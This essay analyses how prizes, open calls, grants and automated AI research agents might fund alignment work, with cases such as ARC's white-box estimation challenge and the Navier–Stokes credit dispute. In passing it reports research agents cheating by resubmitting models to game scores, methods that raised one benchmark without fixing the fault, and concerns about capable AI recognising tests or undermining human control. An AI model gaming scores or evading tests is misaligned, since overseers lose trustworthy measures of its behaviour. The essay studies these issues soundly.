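Similar models may write similar entries, which add less to the chance of finding a working proposal than independent ones do. In the earlier example, where one proposal in a thousand would work, 233 independent proposals had a 21 percent chance of including one that does. If 5,000 machine-written entries are variations on only 50 approaches, and every variation succeeds or fails with its approach, the chance is 5 percent. Real variations would differ somewhat, so this exaggerates the problem, but it shows why the number of entries alone is a poor guide to the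 chance of success.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured the quality and variety of AI-generated ideas. Business students had proposed 200 ideas for products costing up to $50 in 2021, before most people could use AI to generate ideas. The researchers had GPT-4, released in 2023, produce 200 more for the same market, half of them after seeing examples of successful ideas. About 20 college-age people rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

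| Source of ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Average novelty rating | Average similarity within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from students | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% | 0.22 |
| 100 from GPT-4 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% | 0.41 |
| 100 from GPT-4, with examples | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% | 0.43 |

The researchers measured similarity by using software to represent the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. GPT-4's ideas were nearly twice as similar to one another as the students' were, but they still took 35 of the top 40 places. Better writing does not explain their high ratings, because having a model rewrite the students' ideas in the same style barely changed the students' ratings. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it.

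A lack of variety need not make the best entry worse if the average is high enough. But consumers can judge well whether they would like a cheap product, while alignment researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a proposal would control a future AI system. If the popular approach to alignment is wrong, even a large number of polished entries based on it would be worth very little.

How people use the models also affects how similar the ideas are. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for ideas in large batches, the average similarity was 0.32. When they asked for one idea in each of many separate sessions, it rose to 0.55. An open call could easily resemble the second case, because thousands of strangers might paste the same problem statement into the same model. Telling the model to answer as a different randomly chosen person each time lowered the similarity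 to 0.24, close to the students' level, and so did mixing ideas from four companies' models. Entrants might also lower it by adding their own knowledge. The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, and later ones may produce more varied ideas without such help.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems can also do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

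Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks without showing the agent the test questions. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

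A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and a perfect one. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

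For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This does not show that a typical idea from an agent was better, because the agents had about 150 scored attempts at each fault and the researchers had about four. If the two groups' attempts had been equally good on average and equally varied, the best would still have come from an agent about 97 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. But an organiser wants the best method, and testing 150 attempts in two days is an advantage. At Anthropic's figure of $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the hardware for training,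 while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The results held up reasonably well outside the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved performance on a further benchmark unknown to the agents, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This depended on having several benchmarks, because agents given only one could improve their score without fixing the fault. When agents worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but 2 percent on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 12 percent.

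The agents also converged on similar methods. On the fault of giving in to users, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach. In another test, Chen and colleagues started five agents on five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and made no difference to the final score. The agents cheated in only 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

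All of this relied on being able to score the faults, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them. They name eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of the Alignment Research Center's contest, as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. An agent working on that problem could produce 150 proposals just as quickly, but no program could rank them.

### Agents, an open call or both?

An organiser with a scorable problem should probably run AI agents on it first. The curl project tried something similar in November 2026, when Anthropic's scanning service sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. By 14 November the team had confirmed five and judged almost all the others to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*). The team still had to check all 45, but Stenberg thought that people with similar tools would otherwise have found the same problems and reported them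 separately (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

But one set of agents may miss a lot. In May 2026 Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single vulnerability in curl. According to AISLE (2026), outside researchers then submitted many reports, which led to a record number of confirmed vulnerabilities in one release. AISLE sells a competing scanner, so it benefits from this account, but the account fits the evidence that mixing models from different companies produces more varied ideas.

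The organiser could therefore publish the agents' best result and pay outsiders only for improving on it. The Alignment Research Center did much the same by hand when it published the counterexamples that had defeated its own ideas. Someone who merely reruns the same model would then earn nothing, and a program could reject the entry without using the judges' time. Parameter Golf also gave entrants a baseline, and they submitted some new ideas and many small adjustments. But OpenAI did not report what its own agents could have done with the same computing power, so the contest does not show how much the outsiders added.

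People outside the organisation may be more useful for finding faults that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work on when a fault has no benchmark. SafeBench and the Misalignment Bounty paid for new tests or examples of bad behaviour. A similar call could offer a prize for any situation in which the agents' best method fails, and the organiser could check each entry by running it.

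## Problems whose solutions cannot be checked quickly

An organiser can check a fix for a measured fault by running a program, but no program can show that a plan for controlling future AI systems would work. Other kinds of entry fall between these extremes, and the table ranks them by how long it takes to find out whether an entry works as claimed.

| How the organiser checks | Example and time taken | Part of alignment in this class | What a pass leaves open |
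|---|---|---|---|
| Software verifies a formal proof | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 17 hours | Theorems about idealised agents, such as Snyder's on shutdown | Whether a real AI system fits the assumptions |
| A program runs a hidden test | The methods of Anthropic's automated researchers, about half an hour of training before scoring | Measured faults in current models | Faults that the test misses |
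| People try the entry in use | Harrison's watch on its second voyage, five months | Tools for monitoring AI agents at work | Conditions that did not arise in the trial |
| Somebody builds the whole thing | The Sydney Opera House, 16 years from award to opening | Training methods that might fail on much larger models | Whether later models will differ again |
| Nobody can check yet | Eliciting latent knowledge, unknown | Whether systems more capable than their supervisors are honest and accept correction | No entry can pass yet |

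Fast checks tend to answer a narrower question than the one the organiser cares about. Software can confirm that a proof is valid, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that people must still check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians set out to prove. An alignment theorem also has to describe a real AI system. In *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a discussion of a prize for proving alignment impossible, a commenter imagined an AI executive dismissing such a proof by saying that the company's system did not meet one of the assumptions and that another was science fiction.

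Solutions to several useful safety problems can be checked quickly. OscarD considers hardware the most promising subject for prizes, such as a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. An organiser could specify the device's cost and quality and test a prototype. An organiser could also offer a prize for a weak model that catches a stronger one's malicious actions. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find a hidden trigger in a model. They could check the answers easily because they had planted the trigger themselves.

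Even for problems whose solutions take longest to check, an organiser can sometimes show quickly that a proposal fails, as the Alignment Research Center did with its counterexamples. But a prize rewards proposals that work, and confirming that one works is slow.

### Waiting, or paying on an opinion

If it takes ten years to find out whether an entry works, the organiser can either hold the money until then or pay sooner based on the judges' opinion. Some argue that prizes fail on such problems because either choice gives entrants less reason to do good work.

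Consider a researcher who has a 5 percent chance of finding a method that works, and a 60 percent chance that the organiser will recognise it if it does. Recognition is uncertain even after a long wait, because developers may have altered the method or combined it with several others. For a prize of $1 million, the expected payment is 0.05 × 0.60 × $1,000,000, or $30,000. If the money arrives ten years later, it is worth

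$30,000 ÷ (1 + r)^10

today, where r is the yearly rate at which the researcher discounts future money.

| Yearly discount rate | Value today if the organiser pays at once | Value today if the organiser pays after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | $18,400 |
| 10% | $30,000 | $11,600 |
| 20% | $30,000 | $4,800 |

Suppose the attempt takes three months and costs $15,000 in living expenses. It is worthwhile on average at all three rates if the prize is paid immediately, but only at 5 percent if it is paid after ten years. A researcher with savings might have a rate that low, but one who must borrow on a credit card to pay the rent might have one of 20 percent or more. The delay therefore adds to the advantage that people with other income already have in any prize. Entrants must also trust the organiser to be solvent in ten years, and the Future Fund collapsed before it could pay for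 its essay contest.

OscarD counts the delay as an advantage for the funder, who can invest the money in the meantime. At a return of 10 percent a year, a funder who will owe $1 million in ten years needs to set aside only about $386,000 now. An entrant who also discounts at 10 percent values the promise at $386,000, so the delay wastes nothing, and the funder can make up for it by promising more. But an entrant who discounts at 20 percent values the promise at about $162,000, less than half of what it costs the funder. Delay is therefore expensive mainly when entrants are poorer than funders, as they usually are, and so discount more heavily.

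Paying on the judges' opinion avoids the wait but changes entrants' incentives. Suppose the judges would accept 60 percent of the methods that work and 10 percent of those that don't. Leaving rivals aside, the same researcher's expected payment rises to $125,000, of which $95,000 comes from the chance of winning with a method that doesn't work. Spending a spare month on research that doubles the chance of a working method, from 5 to 10 percent, would add $25,000. Spending it on presentation that raises the judges' acceptance of failing methods from 10 to 15 percent would add $47,500, so a researcher who wants the money would do better to work on presentation.

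Judges can value an entry for reasons other than whether it persuades them. In the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges valued some essays for clearly stating a view they did not hold. But judges deciding whether a method will work cannot reward clarity alone, and a clear account of a method with a hidden fault may be the hardest kind of entry to reject.

With these numbers, only 24 percent of the methods the judges accept would work. If they accepted 1 percent of failing methods instead of 10, 76 percent would work. Nobody knows what share of failing methods a jury of alignment researchers would accept, because *TASTE* measured only whether researchers agreed with one another.

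A mistaken award could do more harm than wasting the prize money. The Sydney jury's oversights came to light during construction, when builders could still change the halls. An AI developer might stop testing a method because it won a well-known prize, then discover the method's fault in a system that resists correction. Developers are unlikely to rely on an award for a promising idea, but an award for solving alignment would encourage them to.

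### The Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute's prizes are a useful test of this argument because the institute deliberately waits before awarding them, even though mathematics is the easiest subject to check. *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the current rules, which the institute's board approved in 2018. A solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, then survive at least two years of rigorous examination by mathematicians. It must also win general acceptance, which the institute judges from articles, conferences and other awards. Once these conditions are met, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It accepts no direct submissions and does not explain its decisions to the people it evaluates.

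The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded one of its $1 million Millennium Prizes so far. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about shapes, online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010 (Naru News). At a discount rate of 10 percent, a seven-year wait cuts the value of $1 million roughly in half. Perelman declined the money. According to Daily Baltic, he objected that the institute had not also given the award to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

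The long wait does not seem to have kept mathematicians away from these problems. Most professional mathematicians have salaries, and the problems were famous long before anyone offered money for solving them. The institute's three stated aims are to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to encourage work on the deepest of them, and to recognise historic achievements. Buying solutions is not one of them. The Millennium Prizes therefore show that a slow prize can survive when it isn't the main reason for doing the work, but they are weak evidence that one could persuade people to start work on something else.

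The institute can also wait because little depends on the answer in the meantime. If someone finds a gap in a proof during the second year, mathematicians have lost some time. AI developers release new models every few months, so a two-year examination of an alignment method might finish after they have replaced the models it was meant for.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found a flow that breaks down. The agents took 88 hours to produce the proof. Another model then took 17 hours to translate and check it in Lean, a language in which software can verify each step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require a wait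 of at least two years after publication, which is about a thousand times as long as those 17 hours. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day it was announced, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028.

In OpenAI's solution a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof, also with a Lean version, that the same breakdown can happen with no outside force. Zero force counts as smooth, so their proof appears to meet the official terms too. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the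 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as broadly clear but thinks their paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof.

The computer checks settled correctness within days but could not settle who deserved the credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for most of a year, using models from both companies. On 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It acknowledges that they were first with their Euler result, in which a force acts on the fluid.

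Buckmaster had put the pair's drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, he says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its new model on them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It said in its announcement that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

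Both teams had built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had found how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their version needed a force that was not smooth, so it fell just outside the prize's terms. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two mathematicians were the heroes of the story.

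The institute's rules cover part of this. The institute can add the author of an earlier insight to an award, or give no prize if it cannot decide who deserves one. The rules do not mention AI systems. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but nobody can apply for it anyway, so OpenAI's position doesn't settle whom the institute should choose.

The Clay Mathematics Institute called its process "deliberately unhurried" in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued three days after OpenAI's. In December the institute acknowledged that it had written the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but defended their emphasis on correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its position makes more sense after the dispute than it might have before. Two years may be a reasonable time for deciding who contributed what, though it is far too long for checking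 the logic.

An alignment prize would need rules on credit even if entries could be checked instantly, because a method that works on a real system will probably combine one group's theory with another's training technique and a third's tests. Competition for credit can also make the entries worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on their write-ups, but released them early when word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one paper, which he called "AI slop". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Entrants to an alignment prize would have more reason to worry, since the companies that supply their tools also do alignment research.

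### What a billion dollars might buy

Funders have considered prizes far larger than the Clay Institute's. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list of questions whose answers might help funders spend much more money productively. One was what alignment result would be worth a $1 billion prize. Later that year a junior researcher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours investigating such a prize and warned that the results were very preliminary.

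The study estimated how many hours of research an alignment prize would attract, starting from a guess that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's seven problems. Multiplying by seven gave 7 million hours for all the problems over about 20 years. The researcher then guessed what fraction of that total an alignment prize might attract, and compared the result with the roughly 3.1 million hours spent on AI safety since 2000.

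| | Median case | Optimistic case (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the Millennium Prizes' hours | 1/40 | 1/4 |
| Hours of research | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Addition to all earlier AI safety work | About 6% | About 56% |
| Cost per hour with a $1 billion prize | $5,700 | $570 |
| Cost per hour if $100 million attracted the same work | $570 | $57 |

At Anthropic's figure of $150 an hour for a safety researcher, most of these prices look like poor value. But they are calculated as if the organiser pays the whole prize. If there were only a 10 percent chance that anyone would win, a $100 million prize would cost $10 million on average, and the median price would fall to $57 an hour. One reason not to count on this saving, according to the study, is that a famous prize that nobody won might make alignment look frivolous or badly defined.

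The baseline is the weakest part of the estimate. Many mathematicians would have worked on P versus NP without the prize, so the prize did not buy all of those million hours. Rethink Priorities also came to doubt the comparison, because the Millennium problems already have prestige among academics, which an alignment prize would have to build up. It suggested using earlier alignment contests instead. The Alignment Research Center's contest on latent knowledge drew 197 entries for $274,000. If its entrants spent 43 hours each, the average at InnoCentive, it bought about 8,500 hours at $32 an hour. At that rate, 21 such contests could buy the 175,000 hours of the median case for less than $6 million in prizes, though in later contests the organisers might be paying for the same ideas again.

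An hour of research is valuable only if it addresses a useful question. The hope in the study was that a large prize would attract brilliant people from other fields, whose hours would be worth about as much as those of existing researchers. Marie Buhl, a colleague, objected that if most entrants already worked on alignment, the prize would only redirect them, and that the people most attracted by money might not be the best researchers. Large salaries might achieve more, because they would pay for people's full working time instead of their spare evenings.

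The main obstacle was that nobody had a question worth the prize money. Rethink Priorities wanted one that nearly all alignment researchers accepted, that appealed to the intended entrants, and that had survived criticism from someone highly sceptical of such prizes. A solver would also need to produce clear evidence of success, rather than rely on the approval of "these five alignment researchers". Karnofsky thought that most existing alignment work either avoided the hardest part of the problem or made no sense to outsiders.

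The Future Fund had suggested targets that were easier to check, such as working out everything a particular image-recognition network does. But an organiser could pay a billion dollars for this and still not know how to control a more capable system. The study concluded that a prize should stay close to engineering and advised against an enormous prize for theory.

Well-defined problems have since become more common. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* that safety research used to be frustrating work with little feedback, and now offers many concrete projects with clear goals. This makes it easier both to design small prizes and to hire people for the same projects, but it does not provide a single question whose answer would be worth a billion dollars.

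### A panel that decides when alignment is solved

In July 2026, Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, described a way to offer a prize for solving alignment without specifying what a solution looks like. The organiser would promise perhaps billions of dollars and pay when a diverse panel of AI safety researchers agreed, with a high degree of certainty, that someone had solved it.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously guards against mistaken awards. If five judges each accept 60 percent of working solutions and 10 percent of failing ones, and their errors are unrelated, all five would accept only one in 100,000 failing solutions. They would also accept only 8 percent of working ones, but a large enough prize can make up for the lower chance of being paid. For someone with one chance in a thousand of solving alignment, who expects a ten-year wait and discounts at 10 percent a year, the expected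 payment from a $1 billion prize would be worth about $30,000 today.

The protection depends on the judges making unrelated errors. Suppose one failing solution in a hundred rests on a mistake that all five judges share, such as a false belief about how capable systems learn. If 5 percent of the submitted solutions work, as before, only about 29 percent of the unanimously approved solutions would work. A diverse panel should share fewer mistakes, which is the best reason for OscarD's condition. But nobody could measure how many mistakes the panel still shared until somebody had built the systems in question.

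A diverse panel may also never agree. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* recalled that Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known alignment researchers, could not agree on whether one of Christiano's early proposals was promising. In that proposal, people and AI assistants would together train a more capable assistant, then repeat the process. The commenter expected a similar deadlock over a prize, with the entrant and the judges each demanding that the other prove whether the method would work, which neither could do without an AI system that did not yet exist.

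The panel could wait until such systems exist and have behaved well for years. The prize might still motivate researchers if they trusted the promise of payment, but the verdict would come too late to help a developer choose a method. By then developers would probably have used many methods at once, so the panel would face a much larger dispute over credit than the one over Navier–Stokes.

OscarD suggests that advanced AI could eventually help with the judging. This would be useful for hardware, or for any method that the judges could also test. But a panel deciding whether alignment is solved would face a circular problem, since it would need to know that its AI advisers were honest before relying on their advice about whether AI systems are honest.

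Even if nobody won, a billion-dollar prize would draw researchers away from other work and occupy the experts who had to read the entries. These effects would be negligible only if almost nobody noticed the prize. Supporters of a grand prize overlook them if they argue that even a small chance of success justifies the offer because the sponsor pays only if someone wins. OscarD also warns that entrants may learn to write what the judges want to hear.

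In the comments, Austin preferred a yearly award for the best safety work, with prestige as the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help establish the prestige. OscarD doubted that one big prize at the end is the best approach, because he expected many smaller improvements along the way. A panel waiting for a complete solution would pay for none of them.

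## Ways of paying that rely less on one final verdict

An organiser who doubts that any panel could recognise a complete solution to alignment can ask for something smaller, or pay at a different time. Funders of AI safety work have tried four such designs.

| Design | What the judges check | When | Who bears the loss if the work fails | How the design can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower target | A score on a measurable task | Soon after the deadline | Entrants | Someone meets the target without helping with the real problem |
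| Staged payment | Partial results and the explanations of them | At the end of each stage | Entrants and the organiser | The steps don't lead to the goal |
| Retrospective award | Finished work | Months or years after it appears | Researchers | The money comes too late to change what anyone does |
| Open call for grants | Plans and the people behind them | Before the work | The funder | Convincing plans come to nothing |

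### A narrower target

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public how to make an AI report honestly what it knows, but it could judge the answers only by argument. It later set a problem whose answers a computer can score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) asked for programs that estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The first network had eight hidden layers of 256 artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The organisers chose the weights at random, so the network had not learned anything.

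The simplest way to estimate the average is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs, but making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. A "white-box" method uses the network's weights instead. ARC's own method calculates the average and spread of the first layer's outputs, along with some finer features of their distribution. It uses these to calculate the same quantities for the second layer, and so on to the last, without running the network on any input.

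AIcrowd, the company hosting the contest, multiplies each program's mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, with a fixed minimum for that share. The lowest score wins. A program that only samples gains nothing by using half its budget, since its squared error doubles. The budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that the reference answers took about 15,000 times as much sampling. Prizes depend on a final run with new random networks, so a program tuned to the practice networks should do badly.

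The organisers eventually want to know whether a very capable AI would undermine human control in some unusual situation. If it did so on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss the behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. Testers could construct tempting situations instead, but a capable system might recognise them as tests. A method that worked from the weights might find the behaviour without provoking it. Nobody has a good method of this kind, even for very small trained networks. ARC hopes to develop one for random networks first, then adapt it to track how each training step changes the network.

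In the warm-up round, the leading programs mostly built on ARC's own method. The organisers then increased the depth to 32 layers, where they knew the method was weak. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that variations on sampling tended to do best in the 32-layer round. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, explains that ARC's method fell behind because it makes a small error at every layer and the errors add up. One team found that the method's improvement fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32.

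So the contestants were meeting the target with the kind of method that ARC expects to fail on the question it cares about. ARC had allowed this because it wants whichever method works best. Sampling's success is evidence that ARC's approach still struggles with deep networks, even untrained ones. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the network four times wider and half as deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance. That was a reasonable way to get more ideas of the kind they wanted. But success by white-box methods in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence for the general approach, because the organisers had chosen a network to suit those methods.

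In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, run by Stanford's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS), a submitted program receives descriptions of an AI system and a question, and gives the probability that the system answered the question correctly. The program cannot run the system on the question. The organisers use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Predicting 90 percent scores 0.01 if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. Submissions were open from September to the end of November 2026. Stanford listed no cash prizes, but every team that entered would share authorship of a paper on the results.

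Both contests are easy to score, but neither tests a problem close to alignment. A program could do well in Stanford's contest by learning that newer models answer more questions correctly, which is little help in predicting what any of them would do in a dangerous situation. ARC's contestants can see everything inside a network, but that network has no goals to discover.

A proxy target becomes more dangerous as people and machines get better at meeting it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians usually had to understand something new to solve a famous problem,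 so the proxy was a good one, but it becomes a poor one if a company can get the solution without anyone gaining that understanding.

The same thing could happen in ARC's contest, which encourages the use of language models. In a comment under the survey of Phase 1, one contestant described asking a model to try about 200 ideas and feeling "kind of worthless" as a contributor. A program found this way might score extremely well without ARC learning anything from it that applies to trained networks.

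ARC therefore reserved $30,000 of the $150,000 in main prizes for ideas. Under Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will award this money at its own discretion to the methods that most improve its understanding. ARC expects to start with the explanations of the highest-scoring programs and look for new white-box ideas that made a large difference to the score. This brings expert opinion back into the contest, but the experts can see how well each idea worked, and a bad choice would misdirect only a fifth of the money.

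Contestants can also meet a target by cheating. Hilton and colleagues warned at the start that entrants could tamper with the tool that counts computation. In Phase 1, programs could do calculations outside the tool at a penalty, but in Phase 2 AIcrowd banned this and began checking every submission. One contestant noticed a program that used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public test networks but the same amount on every private one, as if someone had tuned it to the public set. AIcrowd replied in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026) that the final run uses unseen networks, which should remove any advantage from such tuning.

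### Staged payment

ARC's contest also divided the prizes by stage, with $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. A team could win money for its work in July even if someone else overtook it in October. Harrison's interim payments similarly gave him money to live on while he built the next clock.

Staged payment can make a project much less risky for entrants without costing the organiser more on average. Suppose a solution requires five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success once the previous one is complete. An entrant has about a 3 percent chance of completing all five, so a single $1 million prize is worth about $31,000 on average. Paying $32,000 for each completed step costs about the same on average, but gives the entrant a 50 percent chance of receiving something. However, someone who completes all five steps gets only $160,000, which may be too little to attract people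 who would enter only for a very large prize.

The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, shows how an organiser can pay for progress while the main goal remains out of reach. It offers money for AI systems that solve abstract reasoning puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year, nobody won the grand prize, and the best score was 24 percent. The organisers still gave prizes for the highest scores and the best papers. They received 90 papers, up from 47 the year before, and liked them enough to add five more runner-up prizes.

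The organisers added milestone prizes in 2026. One of the first winners was The Duck, a program that ARC Prize (2026) describes as a successor to the winner of an earlier preview competition. The Duck's makers published an account of how it works, in which they report that tools they had designed by hand made it worse. Competitors in the next stage can therefore avoid repeating that experiment.

Publication is the organiser's main protection in a staged contest. Other teams can continue from the leading team's results if it gives up, and can look for faults that the judges missed. ARC's ideas prize requires contestants to explain their method well enough for someone else to reproduce the important parts. Stanford requires the top ten teams to publish their code before they can appear in the final ranking.

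But a contestant who publishes between stages helps rivals. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one contestant who reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than their own, and that almost none of those 864 had been publicly explained. The leaders on the public scoreboard published nothing, although their errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published methods. It is unclear from the survey whether the leaders had a new technique or had partly matched the random errors in the reference answers. Some contestants who did publish left out parts of their methods.

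Keeping their methods secret was probably sensible for the leaders. Suppose a team has a 30 percent chance of winning the $50,000 first prize in Phase 2 if it keeps its method secret, and a 15 percent chance if it publishes. Publishing would reduce its expected winnings by $7,500. AIcrowd offered between $500 and $5,000 for contributions to the community, which would not cover the loss. Contestants could also try for the ideas prize by emailing their explanation privately. An organiser who wants rivals to learn from each other should make publication a condition of every prize at the end of each stage, or pay much more for it.

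Publication does not help if the stages don't lead towards the final goal. An organiser has to know which partial results count as progress, and in alignment people disagree about that. If methods for random networks never extend to trained ones, ARC will have paid for a good solution to a statistics problem that doesn't advance alignment. Its researchers accept that risk, and say that if good methods for random networks don't exist, they want to find out early and give up.

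### Retrospective awards

The Corrigibility Research Fund rewards finished work, so it doesn't have to choose the route in advance. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), it began with a conversation between Max Harms and Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research. McCluskey provided the money, and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure agreed to house the fund and appointed Harms to manage it. Harms planned to give away at least $200,000 in 2026, about half of it as prizes.

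Harms looks for good work on the forums and websites where alignment researchers publish, and asks people to email suggestions. Researchers do not apply for these prizes. Around the time of the first round, which gave $27,000 to six researchers, he had received seven emails, only three of them about prizes. After the $48,000 round in September, the fund had rewarded about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams.

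Harms passed over several of the best-known thinkers on corrigibility, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. He thought they deserved recognition, but he had little money and preferred to give it to people who had not already "made it" and were clearly working on the subject now. This probably makes the money more useful, since an established researcher is less likely to change plans for a few thousand dollars. The AI Alignment Prize, by contrast, gave most of its money to people already in the field. But because Harms excluded some of the strongest candidates, a developer looking for the best work on corrigibility cannot use his list of winners as a ranking. Harms also advises people not to read much into the size of each award.

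The fund relies on the opinion of one person, Harms, who has his own theory that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He has tried to compensate by setting aside prize money for one of his critics. Someone replying to the announcement argued that public research on corrigibility does more harm than good, because it could let a few people use an obedient AI to seize power. Harms disagreed, but said he might give a prize for a good argument for that view, especially if it changed his mind. The offer is generous, but a critic still has to persuade the person they are criticising.

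With retrospective awards, researchers pay for the work themselves and hope to win a prize later. The $75,000 in the first two rounds comes to about $3,100 per researcher, or roughly 20 hours at Anthropic's figure of $150 an hour, which is too little to plan a year's research around. The rules were also hard to predict, since the fund's announcement promised prizes for work done in 2026 but the largest award went to a paper from 2025. Harms calls the awards more ad hoc than he would like. A researcher could also start with one of the fund's grants and win a prize once the work has proved valuable.

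The most useful feature for alignment is that the same work can win more than once, including in later years. Slow checking makes a single large prize a poor incentive, but the delay matters less if the fund can add to an award as evidence comes in. A promising training method might earn $5,000 when it appears, $20,000 after other researchers reproduce it, and much more if it still works on a far more capable model. If the method fails that last test, the fund has lost $25,000 without ever having to declare that the method solves alignment.

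### Open calls for grants

A grant avoids the wait because the funder pays before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project received 800-odd applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 applications, or about one in 13. Grants could be as large as £1 million each, according to The Alignment Project.

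Staff worked with the shortlisted applicants on their research plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Unlike entrants to the Sydney competition, applicants with a good idea but a poor plan therefore had some chance to improve the plan before the final decision.

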